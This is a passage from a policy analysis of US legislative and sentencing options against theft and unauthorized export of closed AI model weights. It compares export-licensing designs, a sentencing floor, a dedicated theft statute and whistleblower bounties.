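Two other bills focus on prevention. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to help AI companies work together against espionage, including model theft (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

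None of these bills is among the three that Eastland named as additions to the annual defense package. Any of these bills that does not pass before this Congress ends will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Four narrower designs

The following options are constructed for comparison and are not pending bills.

BIS could require a license to export weights to any country but exempt transfers that the owner has authorized. Foreign employees could keep working with the weights, and a developer could send copies to its own data centers. The engineer and the hacker would still need a license, so they would break export law by sending the weights abroad without one. Prosecutors would have to prove that the owner did not consent, in addition to everything an export charge already requires. The exemption would also cover the one situation that theft law cannot reach, in which the developer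 itself sends the weights somewhere dangerous.

A license requirement limited to China and the other arms-embargoed countries would keep part of that coverage. A developer could send weights to Ireland without a license but would need one to send them to Shanghai. Without an exemption for employees, it would also need licenses to share the weights with Chinese staff in California. If a thief sold the weights to a middleman in Singapore knowing that they would go on to Shenzhen, the sale could still be an illegal export. If he didn't know, only the middleman's later transfer would violate the rule.

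The Sentencing Commission could instead set a minimum offense level for stealing closed weights. At level 26, the range would be 63 to 78 months even if prosecutors could not prove any financial loss. That would match the largest sentencing gain identified earlier for an export charge, about 11 months of expected punishment, without requiring anyone to get a license. The Commission normally has to send amendments to Congress by May 1, and they take effect in November, so November 2027 is the earliest realistic date. Prosecutors would still have to prove the underlying theft.

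Congress could also pass a separate statute on weight theft, as it did in 1994 for important objects stolen from museums. The statute could make it a crime to knowingly take, buy or run closed weights without the owner's permission. Prosecutors would not need to prove reasonable security measures or benefit to a foreign government. Congress could expressly apply the statute to foreign buyers of weights stolen from American servers. Foreign courts might also extradite more readily for theft than for breaking an American licensing rule. The drafters would have to protect people who download a leaked model without knowing it was stolen, and probably researchers who examine one for safety problems.

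| Design | Engineer sends weights to an unlisted startup in Shenzhen | Hacker takes weights to Shenzhen | Company in Dubai buys a stolen copy | Developer sends its own weights abroad | Burden on people who steal nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide listing | Covered | Covered | Covered if it knows of an illegal export | Covered | High, unless BIS adds exceptions |
| Listing that exempts transfers the owner authorizes | Covered | Covered | Covered if it knows of an illegal export | Not covered | Low |
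| License only for arms-embargoed countries | Covered | Covered | Covered if it knows of an illegal export or sends the copy to such a country | Covered only for those countries | Moderate, mainly for staff from those countries |
| Minimum offense level for theft | Longer sentence | Longer sentence, if caught | Longer sentence, if theft law reaches it | Not covered | Almost none |
| Separate weight-theft statute | Covered | Covered | Covered if Congress applies the law abroad | Not covered | Low, if the law protects innocent recipients |

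None of these designs would make thieves much easier to catch, but paying bounties to whistleblowers might. Tom Lyons, whose organization helps American companies protect their inventions, suggested this in Senate testimony reported by IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026). He said that penalties under economic espionage law were only "a small tax relative to the benefit received". He cited as a model the reward program for securities fraud, which pays informants a share of the money the government collects. An engineer who stole weights might have little money to collect, so Congress would probably have to fund rewards for tips about him separately. Bounties would be easier to fund in a case against a foreign buyer with assets in the United States, and that buyer's staff may be the only people who know where its model came from.
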